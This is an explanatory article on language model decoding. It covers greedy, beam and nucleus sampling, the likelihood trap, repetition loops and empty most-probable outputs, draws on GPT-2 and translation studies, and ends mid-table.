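# The likelihood trap and repetition loops in language model decoding

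## How a language model's predictions become text

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the pieces before it. To generate text, a second procedure picks one piece, adds it to the text, and runs the program again. Choosing whatever the model rates most probable is the obvious policy, but it often works badly. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 Large the opening of a mock news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, then searched for a highly probable continuation. The result starts like ordinary science reporting. It credits a study to researchers from the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, names the same university again as if it were a partner institution, and then repeats the name over and over, separated by slashes.

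Such repetition loops are part of a wider pattern called the likelihood trap, in which text tends to improve as its probability under the model rises, but gets worse past a certain point. A looping model is also a little like a forecaster whose forecasts bring about what they predict, since each piece of text it produces becomes part of the basis for its next prediction. Whether this similarity is more than superficial depends on how language models learn and how people generate text with them, which are quite different processes.

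### Tokens and the chain rule

Language models produce text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. English tokens mostly match whole words, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. A model's vocabulary usually holds tens of thousands of tokens, and the model gives each one a probability of coming next, based on the text so far. The textbook's running example uses a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

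Probabilities for single tokens fix the probability of a whole text through the chain rule:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77 once "all" is in the context. The two-token continuation "all the" then has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. This product is the likelihood of the text. It shrinks quickly as the text grows, because every factor is at most 1, so researchers usually report its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Here the logarithm is −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08.

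The chain rule is necessary because no computer could store a probability for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens. A model computes only one next-token distribution at a time, and multiplying the probabilities of a text's successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text.

### Training on human text, generating from its own

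The model learns its probabilities from a large body of existing writing, the training corpus. At each position in the corpus, it computes a distribution over the next token. The training procedure scores that distribution by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually follows. If "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all", which the model gave a probability of 0.44, the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If it is followed by "that", the loss is 2.53. The procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside its network, to lower the average loss.

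*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) shows that lowering the average log loss is the same as raising the probability of the corpus under the model. Log loss is also a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that the forecast with the best expected score is the one that states the true probabilities. Training on log loss therefore doesn't reward a model for overstating the probability of the most likely continuation. If "all" follows in 44% of such contexts, a model that gives it 90% will do worse on average than one that gives it 44%.

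The model also cannot improve its score by changing the text. Jurafsky and Martin compare training to a game devised by the mathematician Claude Shannon, in which a player guesses the next word of a hidden passage, learns the correct word, and continues from there. Suppose that after "So long and thanks for" the model gives "all" the highest probability, but the human author wrote "your". The model incurs a loss, then predicts what follows "So long and thanks for your". Under this arrangement, which Jurafsky and Martin identify as teacher forcing, the model always sees the real preceding text and never its own best guess. Because the whole passage exists in advance, a computer can score every position at once.

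(This describes pretraining, the first and largest stage. Developers then train most models further on instructions, preferences and reasoning tasks, and some of those later stages do score text that the model itself produced.)

A language model's predictions have no effect on the text it sees in pretraining, but they strongly influence the text it generates, because each chosen token is added to the context for the next prediction. For example, the model computes different probabilities for the next token after "all" than after "your". An odd choice stays in the context and affects later predictions, as does a phrase that has already appeared twice. The model must also run once per token, because the context for the third token isn't complete until the second has been chosen.

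### The predictor and the decoding rule

The predictor is the trained model. At each step, it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, or in Aboulalaâ's words "a measure, not a point". The decoding rule is the procedure that turns those probabilities into text, and it affects how much and in what way they influence the result. An engineer can replace the rule without changing the predictor, and the same predictor may loop under one rule and ramble under another. Bad text alone therefore does not show whether the predictor or the rule is at fault.

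Greedy decoding, the simplest rule, takes the most probable token at every step. Pure sampling, also called ancestral sampling, draws each token at random with exactly the probability the predictor gives it. In the four-word example, a computer could draw a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and output "all" if it falls below 0.44, "the" if it falls between 0.44 and 0.77, and so on. A third option is to search for the mode, the complete text that the model gives the highest probability.

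One might expect greedy decoding to produce the mode. It need not, and a toy predictor from *Machine Translation*, another chapter of the same textbook, shows why. This predictor knows two words, "yes" and "ok", plus a token that ends the text. For the first token it gives "yes" 0.5, "ok" 0.4 and the end token 0.1. After "yes", it gives "yes" 0.4, and "ok" and the end token 0.3 each. After "ok", it gives another "ok" 0.7 and divides the remaining 0.3 between the other two. No text runs past two words. The chain rule then gives every possible outcome its probability:

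| Text | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| ok ok | 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.28 |
| yes yes | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.20 |
| yes ok | 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| yes | 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| ok, alone or followed by yes | 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.12 |
| empty text | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Greedy decoding starts with "yes", because 0.5 is greater than 0.4, and ends up with "yes yes", which has probability 0.20. The mode is "ok ok", at 0.28. Greedy decoding misses it because the advantage of starting with "ok" appears only at the second step, after it has chosen "yes". Pure sampling can return any text in the table, including "yes ok", which neither of the other rules would produce. Over many runs, sampling returns the mode 28% of the time and something other than the mode or the greedy text 52% of the time.

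Pure sampling captures that spread. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods by Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), points out that drawing each token in turn from the model's predictions is mathematically equivalent to drawing a whole text from the model's distribution over texts. Pure samples therefore show what the model has learned about text, without the effects of a decoding rule that alters its predictions.

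### Searching for the most probable text

Finding the mode of a real model is hard. The sure way is to compute the probability of every possible text. *Beam Search*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a 10,000-token vocabulary and texts of ten tokens, which allow 10⁴⁰ candidates. With the same vocabulary and text length, greedy decoding evaluates only 100,000 token probabilities.

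Exact search for the mode is nonetheless possible in some cases. Adding a token never raises a text's probability, so a search program can abandon any unfinished text that is already less probable than the best finished one found so far. Welleck and colleagues describe work that found the true mode of translation models by combining two search methods.

Beam search is the usual approximate method for finding a highly probable text. It keeps a fixed number k of partial texts, where k is called the beam width. At each step it extends each partial text by every token in the vocabulary, computes the likelihood of each resulting text, and keeps the k most likely. With a width of 1, beam search is the same as greedy decoding. In the toy example, a width of 2 is enough to find the mode. After one step the beam holds "yes" and "ok", and after two it holds "ok ok" and "yes yes", with "ok ok" more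 likely. With a real vocabulary, beam search can miss the mode because the partial text that leads to it may drop out of the beam early.

Beam search is also biased towards short texts, because each extra token multiplies the text's probability by a factor below 1. A common correction is to divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens. Translation systems generally use beam widths of 5 to 10, while the search that produced the unicorn text used a width of 32.

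### Reshaping the probabilities before the draw

Pure sampling has the opposite weakness. In any given context, thousands of tokens in the vocabulary would be wrong. Each has a tiny probability, but their combined probability may be large enough to matter. Aboulalaâ uses 3% per step as an illustration. At that rate, a 500-token text is almost certain to contain at least one wrong token, which then stays in the context for every later prediction. Several rules therefore alter the distribution before sampling from it.

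Temperature sharpens or flattens the probability distribution over the next token. The model gives each token a raw score, and the rule divides every score by a number T before the scores are converted to probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, so the result is pure sampling. Below 1, the most likely tokens gain probability and the least likely lose it. As T approaches 0 the rule becomes greedy decoding, which is what people mean by a temperature of 0. Above 1, the probabilities become more equal. At any T above 0, every token can still be chosen.

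Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the others, and rescales the remaining probabilities so they sum to 1. Choosing k is difficult because some contexts allow hundreds of sensible continuations and others allow one or two.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, also known as top-p sampling, to deal with this. Instead of a number of tokens, the user sets a share of probability p. The nucleus V⁽ᵖ⁾ is the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p:

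Σ P(x | earlier tokens) ≥ p, summing over x in V⁽ᵖ⁾

Nucleus sampling sets the probability of every token outside the nucleus to 0 and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they sum to 1. In the running example with p = 0.9, the nucleus after "So long and thanks for" contains three words, "all", "the" and "your", which together reach 0.92. After "So long and thanks for all", two words are enough, because the textbook gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. Top-k sampling with k = 3 would keep three words in both cases.

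### Entropy and perplexity

To compare these rules, researchers need a way to measure how predictable a distribution or a text is. The starting point is surprise, defined as minus the logarithm of a token's probability, the same quantity as log loss. A token with probability 1 carries no surprise, and rarer tokens carry more. Entropy is the average surprise of draws from a distribution:

H = −Σ P(x) ln P(x)

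Entropy is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. The four-word distribution has an entropy of 1.21 nats, or 1.75 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of average surprise, here e^1.21, or about 3.4, which means the next word is about as uncertain as an even choice among 3.4 words. A calculation from Jurafsky and Martin's example scores shows that changing the temperature changes both entropy and perplexity.

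| Temperature | all | the | your | that | Entropy (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.21 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.38 | 4.0 |

A finished text also has a perplexity, calculated from the average surprise of the tokens it contains. If the model gave the two tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, their surprises are 0.69 and 2.08 nats. The average is 1.39 nats, and the perplexity is e raised to that average, which is 4.

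The meaning of perplexity depends on who wrote the text. When the text is human writing that the model has not seen before, perplexity measures how well the model predicts. Lower is better in this case, because a better model assigns higher probability to real text. Perplexity on text that the model generated measures how predictable the output is to that same model, so a low value does not indicate quality. For example, a loop in which every token has a probability of 0.99 has a perplexity of about 1.01, close to the minimum of 1.

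## What comes out when decoding seeks the most probable text

A decoding rule that searches for highly probable text often produces bad text. This problem is called the likelihood trap, where higher probability goes with lower quality. The three main failures are repetition of the same phrase or sentence, fluent but bland text, and empty output.

*Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) names repetition and blandness as the trap's two main failures. The same kind of search also produces a third failure, immediate stopping. When Holtzman and colleagues widened the beam to 64 or more, GPT-2 Large ended its text directly after the prompt, and exact search on translation models often returns an empty translation.

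Researchers worried about bland output before GPT-2 existed. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, described dialogue systems that gave safe replies such as "I don't know" whatever the user had written. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) attributes these replies to the training data, where "I don't know" is common and any particular informative reply is rare. The phrase also fits almost any question, so it is a probable reply to most of them, but a reader who sees only the reply cannot guess the question.

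Li and colleagues used this asymmetry to counter generic replies, scoring each reply by mutual information. This measures how strongly the message and the reply depend on each other, so it penalizes replies that would suit any message. The resulting replies were more varied, and human judges rated them higher. The likelihood objective, which Li and colleagues blame for the generic replies, is only partly at fault. If people do answer "I don't know" more often than they give any other single reply, a model that gives it the highest probability is correct, and the system becomes tiresome when its decoding rule picks that reply every time.

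### Counting loops in GPT-2

The best-known measurements of repetition come from Holtzman and colleagues, who used GPT-2 Large, a model of 762 million parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They prompted it with the opening paragraph, up to 40 tokens, of web documents it had not seen in training. For each decoding rule they generated 5,000 continuations, each ending at the model's end-of-document token or at 200 tokens.

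They computed the perplexity of these texts under GPT-2 Large itself, then counted how many ended in a loop, defined as a phrase of at least two tokens occurring three or more times in a row.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Repetitive texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
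| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Nearly three quarters of the greedy texts ended in a loop. Their perplexity of 1.50 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.67, against 0.08 for human writing. Over 200 tokens, that gives the greedy text a log-likelihood of roughly −81 and the human text one of roughly −503. (The small differences in repetition at the other end of the table mean little, as 0.22% and 0.36% are 11 and 18 texts out of 5,000.)

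Real writing is far less probable than the text beam search already finds, so a more thorough search is unlikely to find good texts with even higher likelihood. When Holtzman and colleagues plotted the probability of each token, human text kept dropping to improbable words, while beam search text stayed predictable. They conjectured that human text does this because people avoid stating the obvious.

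Beam search appears to loop much less than greedy decoding, although its texts are slightly more probable. Widening the beam lowered the repetition rate further, but largely because average length fell steadily, and a text that ends after a few words has no room to repeat a phrase three times. The number of distinct three-token sequences stayed about constant, far below the number in human text. The lower rate partly reflects a shift from endless repetition to immediate stopping, which a loop count doesn't measure, so it isn't evidence that wider beams produce better text.

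That count also doesn't measure blandness, for which Holtzman and colleagues used Self-BLEU. It measures how much each text overlaps with the others, so a higher score means less variety. Human texts scored 0.31, nucleus sampling texts 0.32, beam search texts 0.44 and greedy texts 0.50.

Adding randomness reduces loops only if the decoding rule leaves enough of it. Top-k sampling with k = 40 produced loops in 0.78% of texts. Combining it with a lower temperature of 0.7, as was common at the time, raised the rate to 8.86% and reduced perplexity from 6.88 to 3.48.

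### Ratings that rise and then fall

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured how the quality of text changes with its likelihood. They chose 100 GPT-2 continuations that covered a wide range of likelihoods and asked 146 crowdworkers to rate them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to −58.09 and then fell, a decline they named the likelihood trap.

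The paper illustrates the range with continuations of news and web text. One prompt is a complaint about a company's phone menu, and another describes the Atlanta Falcons' unbeaten start to the 2015 American football season.

| Prompt | Log-likelihood | Continuation | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone menu | −229 | Strings of names and garbled e-mail addresses | Nonsense |
| Phone menu | −86 | Suggests that the company is making excuses | Reasonable |
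| Phone menu | −23 | Finishes the sentence, then copies the prompt | Repetition |
| Falcons | −74 | Compares the team with its 2010 side | Reasonable |
| Falcons | −14 | Finishes the sentence, then copies the prompt | Repetition |

The researchers assigned the labels in the last column, and the crowdworkers rated only overall quality. The repetitive examples would not have counted as loops under Holtzman and colleagues' definition, because the 30-token limit left room to repeat the prompt only once.

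The two sets of measurements are consistent. At the perplexity Holtzman and colleagues found for human text, 30 tokens would have a log-likelihood of about −75, close to the two reasonable examples. At the greedy perplexity, it would be about −12, close to the repetitive ones. The comparison is rough because the prompts and text lengths differ, but it suggests that typical human writing lies on the rising side of the curve, some way short of the peak.

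The curve's shape is more reliable than the exact location of its peak. Each point averages the ratings of only five sentences, and a log-likelihood of −58 would mean something quite different for a text of 300 tokens. Raters also disagreed a lot. In a follow-up with five raters per item, their agreement on which of two texts was better was 0.196, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The averages were more stable. When Zhang and colleagues sent the same 150 tasks to two separate groups of workers, both groups preferred nucleus sampling to the other rules and rated pure sampling far below the rest.

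Zhang and colleagues report that less than 0.5% of the model's probability lay beyond the peak, so pure sampling would seldom land in the trap. Greedy decoding and beam search lead directly into it because they seek high-probability text.

### A sampler that avoids the trap

If quality rises with likelihood up to a known point, a decoder can favour probable texts but discard any that are more likely than that. Zhang and colleagues built a decoding rule, selective sampling, to do this. It uses a global temperature, which sharpens the probabilities of whole texts instead of those of single tokens.

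In the paper's example, a model gives two possible first tokens, A and B, a probability of 0.5 each. A leads to one text with probability 0.4 and another with 0.1, while B leads to two texts with 0.25 each. Ordinary temperature leaves A and B tied. A global temperature of 0.5 takes account of where each token leads, because it squares the probability of every complete text before rescaling. A then has a weight of 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17 and B has 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125, so A's share rises to 58%.

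Rescaling over every possible text is out of the question, but there is a way round it. Selective sampling first draws a text x by pure sampling and throws it away if its likelihood exceeds the cutoff, α. Otherwise it keeps the text with probability

(P(x) / α)^(1/τ − 1)

where τ is the global temperature. With τ = 0.9 and the cutoff at −58.09, a text with a log-likelihood of −60 survives 81% of the time and one at −75 survives 15% of the time. The surviving texts follow the globally sharpened distribution with the trap removed.

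Zhang and colleagues compared selective sampling with temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling on 48 prompts, using nearly 10,000 texts and over 38,000 paired ratings. Since a rule can usually gain quality by giving up variety, they compared the rules at equal entropy. Selective sampling did worse than the other three, which performed about equally well at high entropy. At low entropy, nucleus sampling did best, followed by top-k and then temperature.

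One of the two explanations they offer is that likelihood leaves out something that token-by-token rules supply. To test this, they paired texts from common decoding rules with pure samples of the same total likelihood. Raters clearly preferred the texts made at a temperature of 0.7, though the results for other rules were less certain. Token-by-token rules suppress each unlikely token, whereas selective sampling checks only the total likelihood, so a text with one absurd word can pass if the rest is predictable enough.

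The other explanation is that the same cutoff does not suit every prompt, because how probable a text must be to look suspicious depends on how predictable its subject is. For some prompts almost no samples exceeded the cutoff. For others nearly half did, and selective sampling discarded them and kept the worse ones. The figure of 0.5% therefore can't hold for every prompt.

### Pure sampling and the unreliable tail

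Pure sampling avoids loops almost entirely, but the text it produces often makes no sense. Given the unicorn story, GPT-2 Large wrote about cattle named "Bolivian Cavalleros" that speak a "paradisiacal Bolivian linguistic thing". Given a news report about stranded whales, it wrote about a nonexistent creature called the "umidauda". In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, pure sampling had the highest entropy and the lowest ratings.

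Holtzman and colleagues blame the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of improbable tokens at each step, which they think are sampled too often as a group. One bad choice also makes another more likely, because the model must then continue text unlike its training data.

The perplexities in the table support part of this account. If GPT-2's probabilities were exactly right, its pure samples would have about the same perplexity as human text. Instead, the samples had a perplexity of 22.73, compared with 12.38 for human text. Pure sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged, so the gap must come from the model rather than the decoding rule. Zhang and colleagues point to training with log loss, which severely penalizes a model for giving real text too little probability but penalizes it less for spreading some probability over nonsense. Such a model gives some probability to nearly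 everything people write, and also to a good deal that they would not write.

Nucleus sampling, which cuts off the tail, nearly matched human text in both perplexity and repetition at p = 0.95. It also scored highest, at 0.97, on a test that combines human judgements with model probabilities to measure how hard generated text is to tell from human text. Pure sampling scored 0.67. Without adjustment, methods that cut off the tail scored close to 0 because they give no probability to most tokens, including some that people use, so the researchers mixed a tenth of the original distribution back in for this comparison.

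*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) has since measured how much human writing these cutoffs exclude. The study ran human-written fiction, encyclopedia articles and news through five open models, including the largest GPT-2, and checked whether each cutoff would have kept the tokens the writers chose. Top-k sampling excluded about 18% of the tokens at k = 10 and about 8% at k = 50. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 also excluded about 8%. In a separate test on smaller GPT-2 models, cutoffs excluded a much larger share of content words than of function words such as "the" and "of".

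Their figures also complicate the claim that the tail comes up too often. Human writers chose tokens from the excluded region about as often as the models predicted. For instance, the tokens excluded by nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 held about 8% of the probability on average and made up 8.8% of human choices. Cutting off the tail therefore removes good words along with bad ones. The tail as a whole may have roughly the right amount of probability, at least while the preceding text is human. The problem could be which rare tokens receive that probability, or what happens after an odd one enters the context.

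### How the GPT-2 findings have held up

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, also found that quality rises with probability and then falls. They fine-tuned a smaller GPT-2 on stories and had people rate its output for fluency and naturalness. The worst-rated stories tended to be unusually probable ones. The study provides little evidence about improbable text, because under 5% of its texts were much less probable than average.

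Beam search still has a poor reputation for open-ended writing. In human ratings analysed by Garcés Arias and colleagues, it averaged 2.00 out of 5, the lowest of any decoding rule, though human-written texts averaged only 3.26. It has always worked better in translation and summarization, where the source text limits what the output can reasonably contain. Researchers have long known that very wide beams make the results worse even in these tasks.

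More recent models still repeat themselves, sometimes even with nucleus sampling. Ding and colleagues had Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B and Meta's similarly sized LLaMA-3-8B continue encyclopedia articles, then measured the share of two-token sequences that had already appeared in the same text. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, the share was 81% for Qwen3-8B and 17% for LLaMA-3-8B. These figures are not comparable with Holtzman and colleagues' count of loops, since ordinary prose also reuses pairs of words. But the gap between the two models suggests that the near-human repetition rate GPT-2 showed with nucleus sampling doesn't carry over to every model.

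The relationship changes again in models that developers have tuned to human preferences. Such tuning uses a reward, a score that estimates how much people would like a text. In the idealised case, the tuned model gives each text a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly the reward counts. Taking logarithms gives

ln P_tuned(x) = ln P_original(x) + r(x)/β + constant

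Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* that the left-hand side is almost constant when averaged over many samples from the tuned model, because the average settles near minus the model's entropy. If one term on the right goes up, the other must go down, so large sets of samples that are more probable under the original model earn a lower average reward. The paper derives this trade-off mathematically and also reports finding it in publicly available tuned models. The trade-off applies to averages over many texts, and it equates quality with the reward, which is only an estimate of what people like.

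Questions with a right answer are the main exception to the trap. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sampled whole texts in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, which is equivalent to a global temperature of 0.25. Selective sampling also targeted a globally sharpened distribution, but with a cutoff. Karan and Du's program repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version depending largely on how probable it is. On 500 competition mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 50% to 75%, compared with 69% for ordinary low-temperature sampling. Programming scores also improved.

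For mathematics and code, then, high likelihood can be a good guide to quality, at least with models much stronger than GPT-2. But Karan and Du note that maximising likelihood is not necessarily best for reasoning, and the fourth power worked better than the other settings they tried.

Repetition also returned when the problems got harder and the answers longer. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to Qwen3-4B-Base, allowing up to 8,192 tokens per answer. Accuracy on the 500 problems rose slightly, from 71.1% to 73.5%. On the AIME, a harder American mathematics competition, the method did not consistently beat greedy decoding. The share of AIME answers that ended in repetition almost doubled, from 6.7% under standard sampling to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

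Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, because lower settings, which sharpen the distribution, may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematical and reasoning tasks.

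## Why the most probable text can be bad even if the predictor is perfect

The likelihood trap has two possible explanations. The predictor may give too much probability to bad text, in which case better training should help. Or the most probable text may be the wrong thing to look for, even if the predictor makes no mistakes. A biased coin shows how this can happen.

### A coin that lands heads 70% of the time

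Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a predictor gives heads a probability of 0.7 before every toss. No predictor could do better. Greedy decoding still produces only heads, because heads is more probable on every toss, and this all-heads sequence is also the mode, the most probable sequence overall.

Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, illustrate this with 20 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most probable sequence is all heads, with a probability of 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%. Any particular sequence of 14 heads and 6 tails is 161 times less probable, at about 0.0005%, but there are 38,760 such sequences, and their combined probability is 19%. Sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads account for 53%. With 100 tosses, the number of heads falls between 60 and 80 about 98% of the time, and the probability of all heads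 is about 3 in 10¹⁶.

Information theorists call a sequence typical if its average surprise is close to the entropy of the process that produced it. For a sequence of n tosses or tokens, the condition is

| −(1/n) ln P(x₁, …, xₙ) − H | < ε

where H is the entropy per toss or token and ε is a small tolerance. The coin has an entropy of 0.61 nats. A sequence with exactly 70% heads has an average surprise of 0.61 nats, so it is typical, whereas the all-heads sequence averages only 0.36. As n grows, the typical sequences together take up nearly all the probability. There are roughly e^(nH) of them, so each one has very little. (The theorem assumes a process that runs forever with stable statistics, so it applies only loosely to texts, which end.)

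An all-heads run of coin flips has a perplexity of 1.43, compared with 1.84 for a typical run. GPT-2's greedy texts show the same pattern on a larger scale, with a far lower perplexity than human writing. A perfect predictor would also assign human writing a lower probability than its own most probable text, so this gap alone isn't evidence of a fault in GPT-2.

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports that a language model's predicted next token had appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next token. Some of that difference could arise even if the model made no errors. If "the" is the most likely next word in many contexts, a list of top predictions will contain "the" more often than real text does.

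The coin example doesn't explain why the most probable texts from language models are often empty or useless. A run of heads is unrepresentative, but nothing else is wrong with it, and a text could likewise be unusually predictable and still be good.

### Low-entropy distractors

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that a tiny amount of bad text in the training data can make the most probable text bad, if the bad text comes in few versions and the good text in many. (MAP stands for maximum a posteriori, a technical name for searching for the most probable text.)

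Suppose there are N good texts, all equally likely. A share e of the training examples is replaced by bad texts, drawn evenly from a set of M. A predictor that learns this mixture perfectly gives the individual texts these probabilities:

each good text: (1 − e) / N

each bad text: e / M

A bad text becomes the mode when e / M > (1 − e) / N. Multiplying both sides by MN gives eN > M − eM, and collecting the terms in e gives

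e > M / (M + N)

The paper sets M at 10 and compares two tasks. A simple sentence with a subject, a verb and an object might have 20 good translations. The threshold is then 10 / 30, so a bad text becomes the mode only if more than a third of the data is bad. A scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts. The threshold is then

e > 10 / (10 + 2¹⁰⁰) ≈ 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰

If only one training example in a trillion were bad, each bad abstract would still be more than 10¹⁷ times as probable as any good one. Pure sampling from the same predictor would return a bad abstract only once in a trillion attempts.

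Yoshida and colleagues call such texts low-entropy distractors. Their total probability is small, but it is split among so few versions that each one is more probable than any single good text. An empty reply is a natural distractor because there is only one way to write it, and so is a copy of the input. The paper cites earlier translation experiments in which adding copied sentences to the training data made search produce worse translations.

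When N is much larger than M, the threshold is close to M / N, so doubling the number of good texts halves the amount of bad data needed. The number of good texts grows very quickly with length. At GPT-2's perplexity for human writing, about 12 choices per token, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible texts after 28 tokens, about the length of a long sentence. This figure is rough because GPT-2's own errors inflate its perplexity, but most of what people write is probably closer to the abstract than to the simple sentence.

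The opposite kind of noise spoils samples but leaves the mode intact. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of good 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. A perfect predictor's samples would contain ten misspellings on average, and only about 1 in 38,000 would have none. (The paper gives this probability as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is actually the chance that every word is misspelled.) But the mode would contain no misspellings, because the correct form of each word is more probable than any error. Cutting off improbable tokens or lowering the temperature can therefore help a sampler, but it doesn't protect a search for the mode from distractors.

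### How often the mode is empty

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched for the true modes of neural machine translation (NMT) models. They combined beam search with an exact search, which is guaranteed to find the mode but is too slow for practical use.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) tested an English-to-German model on 2,169 news sentences. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was empty. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored only 2.1 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. Beam search with a width of 10 scored 30.3. It missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of sentences, and these misses kept its translations usable. Widening the beam to 100 reduced the share of misses only to 53.6%.

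Yoshida and colleagues repeated the exercise with a Chinese-to-English model and several general language models. These included Meta's LLaMA-7B and two versions, Alpaca and Guanaco, that other developers had trained further to follow instructions or hold a conversation.

| Model | Task | Empty modes |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer Base | English-to-German translation | 51.8% |
| Transformer Big | English-to-German translation | 25.8% |
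| MarianMT | Chinese-to-English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, trained further on short stories | Writing a story's last sentence | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Responding to an instruction | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | Responding to an instruction | 16% |
| Guanaco | Responding to an instruction | 7.7% |

The first two rows come from Stahlberg and Byrne. The others come from Yoshida and colleagues, who tested all three LLaMA models on the same 1,000 instructions. They also found other distractors. LLaMA's mode often repeated the prompt, and Guanaco's was often part of the prompt. For 46 of the 1,000 instructions, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output", probably left over from its training data.

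An empty reply can be the mode even when the model is unlikely to produce it. LLaMA-7B typically assigned the empty reply a probability of about 1 in 9,000, but for most prompts every other reply was even less probable.

As the distractor argument predicts, both studies found that longer source sentences had empty modes more often, and Stahlberg and Byrne found them for nearly every sentence of more than 40 tokens. In the Chinese-to-English model, the probability of an empty translation did fall as the source grew longer, but more slowly than the probability of any one good translation. If each token of a 40-token translation has a probability of 0.5, the whole translation has a probability of 0.5⁴⁰, or about 1 in a trillion. The empty translation will be more probable than that unless the model gives the end token an even smaller probability at the first step.

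### Modes of a fixed length

If distractors are the only reason the most probable text is bad, then the most probable text should be good once they are excluded. Yoshida and colleagues tested this on the Chinese-to-English model and the story model by searching for the most probable text of a given length, which rules out the empty text.

One news headline reported a bombing in Thailand that killed four people. Its most probable translation was empty, with a log-likelihood of −7.91. The most probable four-token translation was "Four people died", at −9.22. The most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at −9.60. It is accurate and only about five times less probable than the empty one. In general, the shortest modes were often fragments, but the longer ones were nearly always fluent and relevant. For the story model, all 30 randomly chosen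 fixed-length modes in the paper are grammatical and fit the story.

These searches stopped at 12 tokens because exact search takes much longer when short answers are excluded. Realistic translations often run to 30 tokens or more. The limit matters particularly for repetition, since a five-token phrase needs 15 tokens to occur three times. The results show that good short texts rank below the empty ones in probability, but not whether the most probable 200-token text would be a loop.

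Stahlberg and Byrne had searched among longer translations, though only for the 48% of sentences where the search finished in reasonable time. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 on BLEU, slightly better than beam search's 37.0. Setting only a minimum length did not solve the problem, because when they required translations to have more than a quarter as many tokens as the source, many were only slightly longer than that.

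For longer texts, Yoshida and colleagues used an approximate method. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a partial text would end up with a desired property, and added the log of that probability to the beam search score. With LLaMA-7B, the desired property was a high score from a separate model that rates answers. Human raters preferred the guided answers 55% of the time and ordinary beam search 31%, and the rest were ties. This is weaker evidence for hidden good modes, because a classifier trained to recognise good answers does more than remove degenerate ones.

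### Competing explanations

Other researchers explain bad modes differently, and their explanations lead to different predictions for open-ended tasks, such as writing a story, and constrained ones, such as translating a short sentence or answering a factual question.

| Explanation | Open-ended tasks | Constrained tasks |
|---|---|---|
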